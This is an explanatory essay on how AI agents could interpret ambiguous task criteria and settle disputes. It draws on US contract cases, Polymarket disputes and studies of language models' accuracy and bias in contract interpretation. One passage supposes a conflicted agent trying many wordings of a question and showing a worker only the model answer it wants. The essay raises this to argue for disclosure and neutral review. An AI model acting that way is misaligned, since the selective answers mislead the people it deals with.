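Courts still apply the rule last, because it doesn't help them discover what the parties meant. According to the American Law Institute, the US Supreme Court in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019) called the rule a default based on public policy, which applies only after a court has found that it can't discern the parties' intent. New York courts also treat it as a last resort, and vLex's *Construction Against the Draftsman* mentions standard forms as one of the rule's main uses there. If the rule came first, the bridge contractor could demand payment for the underside of the deck just because the other side had written the contract,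 even though both had priced the job by the top.

The order is less settled than this suggests. A judge normally decides whether a contract is ambiguous, and if it is, a jury then decides what it means. Leib and Thel (2016) ask where the rule of reading ambiguous terms against the drafter belongs in that sequence, and whether judges use it to keep the question from juries. They also point out that, outside insurance, lawyers have tended to assume the rule is important without examining it.

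The rule also requires that one party actually chose the wording. The court in *Joyner* quoted the treatise writer Arthur Corbin, who wanted the record to show this. In that case, two experienced parties had argued over the clause at length, so it made no sense to hold it against one of them. In the photo job, the rule would lose its force if the worker had proposed the phrase "95% accurate" in a bid, and it would be weaker if the phrase came from a template that the marketplace made everybody use.

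### When acceptance depends on someone's satisfaction

Some postings give no percentage and promise payment if the client is satisfied. American contract law requires both sides to carry out a contract in good faith, and this duty applies to the client's judgement, so the client does not have unlimited freedom to refuse payment.

When a contract makes payment depend on the client's satisfaction, how much it demands depends on what the client is judging. In *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878), a man had agreed to buy an enlarged portrait of his dead daughter only if it was perfectly satisfactory to him. He disliked it, and Michigan's highest court held that he did not have to pay, however good other people thought it was. In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), the contract for aluminium walls at a General Motors factory gave the owner's representative the final say on artistic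 effect. He rejected the walls because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. The builder recovered its money because the appeal court did not believe that the parties had meant payment for factory walls to depend on one man's taste. Under section 228 of the Restatement, too, the preferred test is whether a reasonable person would be satisfied, where that test is practicable.

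Photo labels are more like factory walls than a portrait, because anybody with the guide can check them. A logo or a poem is more a matter of taste, but even then the client has to be honestly dissatisfied with the work itself. Regretting the price of a logo they like doesn't count. An agent that applies a satisfaction clause should therefore write down what is wrong with the work before rejecting it. If the principal refuses the labels and starts using them the next day, that is good evidence that the stated reason was false.

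### Text first or context first

Lawyers disagree about how much an interpreter should consider beyond the written agreement. Textualists stop at the text if its meaning seems plain, while contextualists look at the negotiations and circumstances before deciding whether it is plain. The law professor Shawn Bayern attributes the disagreement to a tension between doing justice in the individual case and having general rules. In *Contract Interpretation 2.0*, Cunningham (2018) found that scholars from the two camps classified the same states in opposite ways, and he argues for choosing whichever approach suits the task.

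Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott make the best-known modern case for interpreting contracts between business firms by their text. They would normally limit a court to the contract, an account of what the parties did, a dictionary and the judge's general knowledge of the world. Hearing more evidence might make a ruling more accurate, but it costs money. A firm with hundreds of contracts can tolerate individual errors as long as they don't consistently favor one side, because its mistaken wins and losses tend to offset each other. Firms that know a court will hold them to their words can also decide how much to spend on drafting. And a party that regrets its bargain has less opportunity to retell the negotiations in its own favor. Schwartz and Scott would let firms that want a wider inquiry ask for one in the contract.

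Corbin thought textualists were under the illusion that words have meaning apart from the people who use them. In his view, a judge who finds a contract plain on its face is only reporting how someone with the judge's own education and experience would use those words. The judge should therefore look at the surrounding evidence before deciding that the text has one meaning. For example, "square yards of concrete surface" may seem clear to a judge who hasn't seen the estimates.

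Part of each argument applies to an agent that deals with many strangers. The argument that errors average out is weaker here, because a company that posts 500 jobs a year can absorb a few wrong rulings, but a worker who receives one loses 60 hours of work. The worker also didn't choose how much to spend on drafting. The concern about reconstructing negotiations applies fully, since by this stage each side knows which account would benefit it.

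Strangers who take the same job may also have been told different things about its terms, a problem that two firms negotiating with each other do not have. If the principal explained "accurate" to one of fifty workers in a private email, the other forty-nine cannot see it. Under Section 211 of the Restatement, courts read standard terms, wherever reasonable, as treating everyone in a similar position alike, whatever each person knew. They look to the reasonable expectations of an average member of the public. The official comment accepts that some sophisticated customers who noticed the ambiguity before they signed will benefit from this rule.

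So context should count if all the performers could see it. An agent can use the attachments, the answers it published and its earlier public rulings. It should leave out private messages that only some performers received, except when deciding what it owes a recipient. Corbin's warning applies to the agent itself, because a language model judges whether a phrase is plain from the text it learned from, and the people who took the job may use the phrase differently.

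Published definitions deserve weight for the same reason, but only if people could find them in time. *C & J Fertilizer v. Allied Mutual Insurance* (1975), also from Open Casebook, concerned a burglary policy whose fine print required visible marks on the outside of the building. Thieves had stolen nearly $10,000 of goods, chiefly chemicals, leaving tyre tracks in the mud and a broken inner door but no marks on the building's exterior. Iowa's Supreme Court reversed the insurer's win, noting that the policy had arrived after the sale and that even the insurer's agent was surprised when the company refused to pay. A definition of "accurate" on line 340 of a scoring script would raise the same problem, because people relying on the criterion could easily miss it.

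### Applying the procedure to the photo job

Suppose the agent has only the original posting, with no scoring sheet or messages about accuracy, and the worker delivered everything at once.

| Evidence | What it shows | Which reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | The job is labelling, so "accurate" most naturally describes labels | Per label, slightly |
| Rest of the posting | It gives totals for photos and labels but no way of counting | Neither |
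| Purpose | The posting does not mention how the buyer will use the labels | Neither |
| Earlier messages | None about accuracy | Neither |
| Price | $2,000 covers 60 hours of labelling, and also ten more of checking | Neither |
| Conduct | One delivery, so no pattern of acceptance | Neither |
| Trade usage | Divided | Per photo, for some readers |

The entry on trade usage is less obvious than the others. The standard accuracy function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, counts an item with several labels as correct only if every label is right. A principal who uses such tools could honestly say that "accuracy" means the per-photo rule in the field. But programmers use that function to score software, and the worker may never have heard of it. As in the chicken case, the principal would have to show that this worker knew the usage or that nearly everyone in the field does.

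On this evidence the per-label reading is somewhat better. If an agent finds the evidence evenly balanced, it should next ask who had reason to know of the other reading. The agent wrote the sentence, had access to the principal and could have tested the wording on a second model, though the worker could have asked too. If that doesn't settle the matter, the agent should apply the rule against the drafter, because it alone chose the words. The work passes and the worker gets $2,000. The principal's current wishes play no part at any stage.

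A small change in the facts can reverse this result. If the attached guide had told workers that the buyer sends back any photo with a wrong label, the posting read as a whole would support the per-photo rule. The delivery, with 880 correct photos, would fail, and the agent would not need the rule against the drafter. If instead the worker had delivered five batches and the agent had approved the first four label by label, knowing that some photos contained mistakes, the case for the per-label rule would be strong even without the rule against the drafter.

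### A "permanent" peace

The last step is harder in prediction markets, because neither side of the bet wrote the terms. In June 2026, Polymarket had a market on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that the agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* adds that temporary agreements did not qualify.

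Just before the deadline, the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding that declared "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" and committed both countries to reach a final agreement within 60 days, according to Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*. One trader, whom Ynet calls B., was sure that no permanent peace was possible before a nuclear deal, so he kept his "No" position when the price turned against him. He could have sold and recovered part of his money, but he held on and lost 100,000 shekels. Buyers of "Yes" had relied just as much on the opposite reading.

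The market's title supports B., since few people would ordinarily call a 60-day negotiating period a permanent peace. But the rules defined the phrase, and a specific definition outweighs a general title. That definition depended on what the agreement explicitly indicated, and the agreement used the word "permanent". The 60-day clause is consistent with that word if the fighting was to end for good while talks continued about sanctions and the nuclear programme. The opposite reading gives "permanent" little meaning, but it has some support, because people who promise to negotiate a final agreement usually regard the present one as provisional. "Yes" therefore seems the slightly better answer on permanence.

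Two days after the deadline, President Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them". The rules concerned what the agreement stated by 15 June, so this remark matters less than it seems to. A promise can be permanent even if a party later breaks it.

The date was a separate problem, and "No" had the stronger case on it. According to Ynet, the terms required both countries to sign officially by the deadline, or both governments to announce publicly that they had signed. The formal signing took place on 17 June. Supporters of "Yes" relied on Trump's statement that the deal was "now complete" and on Iran's confirmation that the two countries had finalised a memorandum. Those statements show that the governments had reached a deal, but they are not enough if the rules required confirmation of a signature. An administrator that asks only whether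 the peace was permanent would miss this problem, and would also miss that later markets, such as the one for 30 June, did not have it.

Holders of UMA tokens, who vote on disputed Polymarket outcomes, chose "Yes". More than 99% of the voting power had backed it while voting was still open. That near-unanimity is weak evidence of what the words meant, because voters in the minority lose tokens to the majority, which gives every voter a reason to predict the winner as well as to read the rules. Ynet also notes that nothing stops people with money on the outcome from voting.

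If the administrator could not choose between the readings, the rule against the drafter would not help, because Polymarket wrote the terms and ruling against it would not favor either group of traders. Section 201 doesn't help much more, since buyers and sellers are anonymous and neither had any special reason to know how the other read the terms. Treating the bet as void, as in the case of the two ships, would mean returning stakes in contracts that had changed hands many times. Paying 50 cents to each side would take 40 cents from someone who had bought "Yes" at 90, so it would not be neutral.

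The burden of proof is a more workable tie-break. Whoever claims the event happened has to prove it, and if they can't, the market resolves to "No". This is fair only if the exchange announces the rule before trading starts, so that buyers of "Yes" can pay less to account for the risk. The rule would probably have decided the 15 June market the other way on the signature question.

Traders who traded after the dispute began have a weaker claim to have relied on a particular reading. 杨 writes in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, a Chinese financial news report, that Polymarket kept the market open during the dispute and that trading in the 15 June contract came to up to $66 million. Ynet later gave a total of $177 million. More than half of the trading therefore took place after the challenge, when traders could see that the wording was in doubt and were betting partly on the vote. The exchange has to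 pay them on the same reading as everyone else because they hold the same contracts, but their losses are a poor reason for preferring one reading to another.

### Zelenskyy's suit

Traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) recounts that some participants called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie or that the pieces didn't match. Traders proposed and disputed both outcomes, and the final answer was "No".

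Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* quotes a menswear commentator who thought that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one. Under the order of inquiry, that supports "No", because technical meanings govern within a technical field and the bet was open to the general public.

The ordinary meaning of "suit" was hard to pin down, because newspapers disagreed with the commentator's guess about how most people would use the word. When Zelenskyy wore a dressy jacket to the Pope's funeral earlier that year, most media organisations declined to call it a suit, and UMA's voters ruled that it wasn't one. He kept to the same borderline style over the following months, but the media began calling it a suit. The voters were supposed to follow both their past rulings and the media consensus. These now conflicted, and the voters switched sides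 several times.

The conflict depends partly on what a past ruling commits an administrator to. If the funeral ruling established that clothes of this kind are not suits, consistency favoured "No". If it established that an outfit is a suit when the press generally calls it one, applying the same test to the summit favoured "Yes". Traders could reasonably have relied on either reading. The administrator could have prevented this by publishing a sentence with the first ruling saying whether it rested on the cut of the jacket or on how newspapers described it.

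## How accurately AI systems interpret unclear terms, and when to hand the decision over

An administrator can ask the right questions in the right order and still misread the evidence. Researchers have measured how well language models interpret contracts and judge the outcomes of bets, and their results can help an agent choose which disputes to settle itself and which to pass to someone else.

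### Restoring a hidden term

An interpretation is hard to grade when the contract is incomplete and the parties' later accounts tend to be self-serving. Arbel and Hoffman avoided this problem by taking signed contracts, removing a clause that the parties had negotiated, and writing a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose one of four outcomes, and the removed clause determined which one was right.

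The main test used three contracts. In one, a musician cancelled a concert after a fall, and the booking agency still wanted its commission. The hidden clause entitled it to the money unless the agency's gross negligence had caused the cancellation. In another, an injured worker accepted a settlement without consulting his lawyers, who then claimed their percentage. In the third, a manufacturer made 110,000 extra bottles because a drinks company expected to need them, but the drinks company later refused to take them.

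Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The 465 members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time, the 48 lawyers and judges 59%, and six language models 88%. The difference between the public and the legal professionals was not statistically significant. Among the models, Claude Opus 4.6 got every answer right, while GLM 5.1 scored 70%.

In 84 runs, a model correctly found that the drinks company had to pay for the bottles, but it never identified the right price. In 81 of those runs, the model chose the price listed in the contract, but the hidden clause let the manufacturer charge either the current market price or its materials and storage costs. An administrator that has decided who wins should therefore check separately how much is due.

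### Unusual terms

The models relied partly on what such contracts usually contain. Given only a contract's title and the dispute, they were still right 68% of the time. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts to favour the opposite side, accuracy fell to 60%, because the models tended to answer according to the usual arrangement.

A larger test on 119 recent commercial contracts gave a similar overall result, 87%. The models recovered 93.6% of the terms that followed normal practice or the law's default rule, but only 59.8% of those that didn't. The lower figure is a rough estimate, because by these percentages only about 22 of the 119 terms were unusual, and a language model decided which ones were. Arbel and Hoffman point out that 59.8% is still higher than every human group's score, but the people in their study never saw these contracts.

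The figure matters to a performer with a non-standard deal because the mistakes tend to favour the usual terms. Suppose a labeller accepts a lower price in return for payment after each batch, when most clients pay only at the end. The principal cancels halfway through a batch, and the posting doesn't cover this. A model that fills the gap with the usual term may decide that an unfinished job earns nothing, and the labeller would lose the protection they accepted a lower price to get.

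A second model may not catch the mistake. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, each of which reversed a common default, and they all gave the same wrong answer on two of them. The labeller should therefore ask for a sentence on what happens to an unfinished batch. If the dispute has already arisen, the administrator should get a human opinion because the term is unusual.

### Unstable answers and missing ground truth

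The masking experiment was partly a reply to critics of an earlier one. In that experiment, Arbel and Hoffman asked a model about a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of the marriage up to the day either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. The model's output favored the second filing by more than 100 to 1.

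Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, put the same question to a later version because OpenAI had withdrawn the original. The later version favoured the first filing by more than 2 to 1, but its answer also depended on grammar, with "first" more likely when its sentence referred to "the filing" and "second" more likely when it referred to "the date of the filing". When the question was multiple choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet chose option A more than 90% of the time, whichever date it contained. GPT-4 Turbo seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but its answers varied with the names. It immediately chose the second date 18% of the time when Jennie filed and Mark paid, and 49% when they swapped roles.

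These models date from 2024 or earlier, but Grimmelmann and colleagues also raise an objection that applies to models of any age. A model could give the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing. They argue that no experiment can show that a model's legal interpretations are correct, because there is no accessible set of correct answers to compare them with.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers to questions about ordinary meaning were at best moderately correlated with people's answers. In *Beyond Words* (2026), Scher asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal text in eight federal appeal cases was ambiguous, and its answer differed from the court's in half of them. Eight cases are too few to establish an error rate, but such errors matter because an agent that wrongly treats a criterion as clear will not look at evidence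 beyond the text. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) warns that users can easily steer models towards the answer they already prefer.

Jonathan Choi tested the effect of wording by rephrasing each of five legal questions 2,000 times, and concluded that models are unreliable judges. Arbel and Hoffman calculated from his figures that GPT-4.1 would change its verdict in at most 3% of the rewordings on two questions, and in 2% to 9% on a third. On the other two, its verdicts were close to random. They add that the model's answers about ordinary meaning were no further from the average human answer than a typical person's.

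Masking answers part of this criticism because it provides an answer key, at least for terms that the parties agreed and wrote down. Varying the order of the options and using six models also make it unlikely that the 88% came from a preference for option A. But masking can't be used to grade answers about something the parties never settled. In the photo job, if the principal and the worker sincerely disagreed about whether "accurate" referred to labels or photos, there is no hidden clause that would prove either of them right.

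In close cases, the wording of the question can still change a model's answer. In a further test on 145 contracts, Arbel and Hoffman asked models in separate sessions whether one party should win and whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, the result depended on which party the question named. An agent can run the same check by asking one copy of a model whether the worker should be paid and another whether the principal may refuse. If the answers conflict, the agent has good reason not to rely on either.

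### Agreeing with a contested vote

Prediction markets provide a larger set of disputes. Wen and colleagues, who described the bets on Zelenskyy's suit, tested five models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers used its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final decision of UMA's voters in 232 cases, or 89.58%. A version of GPT-4o had the lowest score, 71.43%. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but did nothing else to stop them from finding the result online.

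The models could hardly predict disputes from a market's rules. Wen and colleagues tested them on 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time and found only about a third of the disputed markets. The researchers infer that disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting news reports. An agent therefore can't rely on a model's reading of its criteria to rule out later disputes.

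A model can match a contested vote and still be wrong, because UMA's voters have incentives that can lead them to depart from the best reading of the rules. A model that answered "No" on the Iran market because no signing took place by the deadline would have been marked wrong in a test like this one. The voters might therefore have been wrong in some of the 27 disagreements, and both the voters and the model might have been wrong in some of the 232 matches.

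Raw agreement also counts matches that a model could get by luck. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examines 21 models as judges and argues that exact agreement overstates how well a judge can tell good answers from bad ones. For instance, if 70% of a set of disputes ended in "No", a program that always answered "No" would score 70%.

### Why debate scored worse than voting

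Kota's test used 1,189 questions that the exchange Kalshi had already resolved. For each question, three models received the same ten or so search results, answered yes or no, and rated their confidence. Always answering "No" would have scored 59%. The best single model scored 82.42%. A vote that gave more weight to confident answers scored 83.43%, about 60% of the way from 59% to a perfect score.

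Voting added so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Three models that were each right 82% of the time and erred independently would reach about 91% by majority vote. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. One bet was on whether the word "Star" would appear in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. One model took Star to be a performer, the other two failed to find the word in the sources, and all three wrongly answered "No".

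In a second version, where the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers, accuracy was only about 76%. Kota attributes this to persuasion. When nobody can verify the reasoning step by step, a confident but mistaken model can persuade a correct one to change its answer. Earlier research had found that debate improved arithmetic, where a model can check each step. Kota's explanation fits some cases. For example, the OpenAI model, which shared the fewest errors with the others, changed 26 correct answers to wrong ones and only 16 wrong answers to correct ones.

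However, persuasion explains very little of the drop. Across all three models, 45 changes made an answer worse and 43 made one better, for a net loss of two answers out of 3,567. The debate version got about 80 more questions wrong than a majority vote, and nearly all of the difference appeared where the models had agreed before any discussion. Their unanimous first answers were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the voting version. The two versions used different instructions for the first round, which may have caused more of the errors than the debate did.

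An administrator still has a reason to collect the models' answers separately before any discussion. Debate did not improve the answers in this experiment, and letting models influence one another can hide a disagreement that would have given the agent reason to be careful.

### Deciding only the clear cases

In the voting version, the models' answer was right 88% of the time when all three agreed and only 58% when they split. Confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones only when the models agreed. Kota therefore suggests letting the system decide a question only if the vote is unanimous and average confidence is high (about 0.91 or more in this test). In the test, 47% of the questions met both conditions, and the system answered 97.87% of those correctly.

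The table shows what three possible rules would do with 1,000 similar questions.

| What the models decide | Questions decided | Wrong decisions | Questions passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unanimous, confident answers | 474 | 10 | 526 |
| All unanimous answers | 823 | 96 | 177 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 166 | 0 |

The drop from 166 errors to 10 doesn't include mistakes people make on the 526 questions handed to them. The models would have got about 156 of these wrong, or 30%, so handing them over reduces errors only if people get fewer than 30% wrong. If people got 10% wrong, they would make about 53 mistakes, which with the models' remaining 10 makes 63. That would be 103 fewer than if the models decided everything, or about one error avoided for every five reviews. At $20 a review, the rule would save money if a wrong decision cost more than about $100 on average.

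An administrator shouldn't copy the 0.91 threshold. Kota set it and measured its accuracy on the same questions, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new ones, and another model's 0.91 may mean something different. The threshold should be based on the agent's own record of past decisions, including those that someone later overturned. The test also counted an answer as right if it matched Kalshi's ruling, and most of the questions were about what had happened, not what a term meant. Accuracy was 93% on questions about sports but 58% on questions about companies.

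The models also had to answer yes or no even when the evidence was insufficient. UMA's bot, by contrast, can reply that it is too early to decide. An agent that consults models about an unclear criterion should let them answer that the terms do not settle the question, and should hand over the decision if any model gives that answer.

### When the agent has a stake

Models stronger than any in these tests were available by late 2026 and would probably make fewer mistakes. But greater ability does not remove a conflict of interest. A stronger agent in the photo job would still be working for the side that saves $2,000 under one reading.

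Such an agent could get the answer it wants without lying. Suppose each wording of the question has an independent 30% chance of leading a model to choose the per-photo reading. If the agent tries ten wordings, it has a 97% chance of getting that reading at least once. It could then show the worker only the favourable answer. People's judgements can also be biased towards what they want. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment in which people's opinions about whether a law was ambiguous tended to follow their policy preferences.

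Arbel and Hoffman propose a "choice of model" clause, which specifies, before any dispute, which model to use and how to question it. Both sides can try the contract on that model before they agree. A worker could ask whether 150 mistakes spread over 120 photos would pass, and decline the job if the answer was no. The clause also prevents either side from picking a more favourable model afterwards. But a worker who can't negotiate has to accept the principal's choice, and the developer may later withdraw that model. Under the default rule that Arbel and Hoffman favour, a clause that names no version would apply to the successor. The prenuptial agreement shows that a successor can reverse the answer, so the posting should explain what happens if the named model becomes unavailable.

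An agent should hand the decision over whenever its reading of the criterion benefits itself or its principal, however confident it is. If it concludes that the criterion favours the worker, its conflict of interest gives no reason to doubt that conclusion, so the agent in the photo job could pay under the per-label reading without an outside ruling, unless the principal produced evidence that the agent had overlooked.

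### Large losses and genuine disagreement

The size of the possible loss matters even when the agent has no stake. The rule for when to ask a question also works here, once it allows for mistakes by the neutral party. If *a* and *n* are the chances that the agent and the neutral party decide wrongly, *L* is the loss from a wrong decision and *H* is the cost of handing over, the agent should hand over when

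(*a* − *n*) × *L* > *H*

Suppose an independent marketplace agent judging the photo job has a 35% chance of misreading "accurate", while an experienced reviewer has a 15% chance. If a wrong decision costs one side $2,000, using the reviewer reduces the expected loss by $400, which justifies a $60 fee. On a $5 job, the reviewer would save only $1, so the marketplace could instead use a default it announced in advance, such as paying the worker when the evidence is evenly balanced.

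*L* is smaller if someone can correct the mistake later. While the $2,000 is in escrow, either result is easy to reverse. Once the money has gone to an anonymous account, or a market has paid thousands of traders, a correction may be impossible. The agent should therefore keep disputed money where it is until the neutral party decides.

Disagreement among the people who relied on a term is another reason to hand the decision over. If two labellers working on separate batches understood "accurate" differently before they knew their scores, that is direct evidence that ordinary readers can take the word either way. A model's high confidence in one reading should not outweigh it. An objection from someone who has just lost out under one reading is weaker evidence.

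UMA discourages weak objections by requiring a deposit from anyone who challenges a result, and Kota reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposed outcomes. A deposit would be harder on a labeller who has already worked 60 unpaid hours. The administrator could instead ask the labeller to state the reading they relied on and point to the words that support it.

### What the neutral party needs

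A neutral party should have no financial stake in the outcome, and neither side should be able to choose or replace them alone. A second copy of the agent's model does not meet this standard, and a model from another company may share the same errors. A person may be preferable for serious disputes, because Arbel and Hoffman cite research in which people saw proceedings before human judges as fairer than those before AI judges.

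The administrator should send the neutral party a file that both sides can see, containing:

- the criteria in the version that the performer read, with any attachments and published answers;
- each side's reading in its own words, with the evidence for it;
- what people did in reliance on the criteria, when they did it and what they stand to lose;
- who gains from each reading, including the agent and its principal;
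- every answer the agent got from a model, including unfavourable ones, with the model's version, the exact prompt, the settings and whether it could search the web.

Arbel and Hoffman recommend similar disclosure when a party offers a model's answer in court, so that the opponent can repeat the query or try a different one. Scher argues that a judge who consults a model privately may be breaking the rules against ex parte communication, meaning contact about a case that excludes the parties.

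The order in which the neutral party reads the file can also affect the decision. Kota cites a study in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was right. The agent should therefore report early that the models split two to one, but withhold its own argument until the neutral party has formed a first view. In the photo job, the reviewer could also decide what "accurate" refers to before seeing the scores.

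## Changing criteria for work still to come

A neutral reviewer can decide what "95% accurate" meant in a finished job, but the principal may still want every label in a photo to be right from now on, perhaps because its shop has started showing customers all five labels together. An administrator that could never change its criteria would have to keep buying labels its principal no longer needs, or stop posting jobs. It would also have a reason to write vaguer criteria from the start. Performers can therefore accept a power to revise criteria, and even benefit from it, as long as they hear about a change in time to act on it and the change doesn't apply to work they have already done.

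### Agreement and notice

Once a worker has accepted the photo job, neither side can change the contract alone. US common law traditionally also required fresh consideration, meaning each side had to give something new in return for the change. Under section 89 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an agreed change can be binding without fresh consideration while the contract is still under way, for instance if the change is fair given circumstances the parties had not anticipated. For sales of goods, section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code drops the consideration requirement. The *Sales and Leases Outline* explains that both parties must still agree and that the change must be in good faith.

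Labelling is a service, so section 89 is the more relevant rule. If the principal had merely changed its mind, a worker who agreed to the per-photo rule for the same $2,000 might not be bound by that agreement. Extra pay for the stricter standard would remove that doubt.

An administrator can't get people's agreement by editing a web page they have no reason to visit. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendments Unilaterally Posted to Website* (Kim, 2007) describes *Douglas v. Talk America*, in which a company took over a customer's telephone service and posted a new contract on its site. The contract added charges, compulsory arbitration and a ban on class actions. The customer paid automatically by credit card and never saw it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, held that the new terms did not bind him, because a revised contract is only an offer until the other side accepts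 it. Customers have no duty to keep checking whether their terms have changed. This customer would have had to visit the site daily and compare the two contracts word by word to find out.

As the law firm Fenwick (2007) pointed out at the time, the ruling has a gap because the judges had not seen the original contract, which might have allowed changes by posting. The point about daily checking is also weaker when the performer is an AI agent, which can compare two versions of a posting in seconds. But an agent in the middle of a task may be working from a copy it saved on the first day, and it won't check for changes unless it has a reason to. The administrator can easily send everyone who has accepted the job the new text, with a new version number and the altered lines marked.

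### Arrangements with no end date

One side has more freedom to change the terms by giving notice when an arrangement is open-ended, as when a worker labels 100 photos a day for as long as both sides like. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell promised to find its managers other posts if it abolished their jobs, so long as no change materially affected its business plan. It warned them in January 1990 that the policy might not last, announced its end in October 1991 and ended it in April 1992. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled for the company by four votes to three. It held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't interfere with vested benefits, meaning those employees have already earned, such as a pension. The court also held that the managers who stayed had accepted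 the new terms by continuing to work.

The dissenting judges thought the promise did have an end, because it was to last until the company got into serious financial trouble. Pacific Bell had chosen not to argue that it was in such trouble. In the dissenters' view, the ruling let an employer drop a promise of job security in the kind of downturn when employees would need it. The majority answered that the condition set no definite end, because nobody could measure a change in "business plan achievement".

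Even under the majority's rule, notice alone would not let the agent change the standard at photo 500 of a fixed job, because the job has an endpoint anyone can identify, the delivery of the thousandth photo.

Other courts have protected employees more strongly. In *Demasse v. ITT Corp.* (1999), which the California judges discuss, Arizona's highest court required employees to agree to a change in a binding layoff rule. Otherwise an employer could rewrite the rule and dismiss people under it the same day. The same court was readier to accept silence from bank customers. According to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2023), a credit union had added an arbitration clause to Eva Cornell's accounts through a notice on her electronic statements, and she never responded. In *Cornell v. Desert Financial Credit Union*, the Arizona Supreme Court adopted section 3 of a draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts,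 whose final version came out in 2024. Under the court's rule, a business can change its standard terms in a continuing relationship if:

- the original terms said that it might;
- the customer received reasonable notice and could refuse the change while keeping the relationship as it was;
- the customer carried on after a reasonable period for refusing.

The option to refuse a change and keep working under the old terms matters a good deal. For some mass-market contracts, the Virginia Code instead gives a right to end future performance under the contract when a material term changes. A labeller who works in small batches and is paid after each one loses little by leaving between batches. But one who leaves halfway through a 1,000-photo job may get nothing for 30 hours of work, so a right to withdraw protects that worker only if it comes with pay for the finished half.

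### Promises that one side can rewrite

A clause that lets the administrator change anything at any time can make the administrator's own promises empty, even though including it seems cautious. Blockbuster's terms for renting films online allowed the company to modify them at its sole discretion, with or without notice, and sent all disputes to arbitration. When customers sued because Facebook was showing their rentals to their friends, Blockbuster asked for arbitration, and a federal court in Texas refused in *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc* (2009). Nothing in the terms stopped Blockbuster from rewriting the arbitration clause and applying the new version to a dispute that had already begun. Its promise to arbitrate was therefore illusory, meaning that it did not limit what the company could do. The court thought it irrelevant that Blockbuster had never tried this.

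The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, reached the same result in *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness, USA, Inc.* (2012), where a gym chain wanted to send a former sales representative's claim to arbitration. The company had to give notice of changes, and employees had to accept them, but the Fifth Circuit found this insufficient because the company could still take arbitration away from an employee who had already asked for it. Neither company could enforce its clause because each had kept too much power over it.

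Both courts pointed to a short fix in an earlier Texas case. Halliburton had reserved the right to amend its arbitration programme, but no amendment applied to a dispute it already knew about, and it had to give ten days' notice before ending the programme. In *Asmus*, the California judges similarly held that Pacific Bell's promise was real because the company had to follow the policy while it lasted and could end it only within limits.

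These disputes were about arbitration and job security, but the same reasoning applies to success criteria. An agent that says "We pay if 95% of labels are correct, and may change this at any time" has promised nothing if it can raise the figure after scoring the work. The worker would have a promise to rely on if the agent could change the terms only for jobs the worker had not yet accepted.

### A worker halfway through

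Suppose the worker accepted version 1 of the rewritten posting, which counts every label separately, and has spent 30 hours, worth $600, labeling 500 photos. The principal then decides that a photo should count as correct only if all its labels are. As before, about 12% of the photos will contain a mistake unless the worker checks them, which takes ten hours, worth $200, per 1,000 photos. The agent could keep the old rule for the whole batch, apply the new rule only to photos labeled after it notifies the worker, or pay the worker to switch the whole batch to the new rule.

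| | Old rule throughout | Split at notice | Paid switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's total hours | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Price | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,200 |
| Price minus the worker's time | $800 | $700 | $800 |
| Photos with every label right | About 880 | About 940 | Nearly 1,000 |

The split takes $100 from the worker unless the price rises by that much. Judging the first half alone can also fail a worker who could have passed under version 1, which allowed 250 mistakes anywhere in the 5,000 labels. A worker who made 150 mistakes in the first half while getting used to the guide could still pass by making no more than 100 in the second. But the first half alone scores 94%, below the 95% that version 1 required of the whole batch. An agent that splits a batch should therefore accept the first half unless it already contains more than 250 mistakes.

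Paying $200 for the switch gets the principal about 120 additional correct photos, at $1.67 each. A principal that values each one at less than that should keep the old rule. But $200 is probably too little to compensate the worker, because the per-photo rule also makes failure more likely. If the worker sees a 5% chance of failing and earning nothing, the price has to rise to about $2,320 to leave them as well off as before. The worker could hold out for more, but not much more, because the principal can always accept the labels under version 1 and hire someone else to check them.

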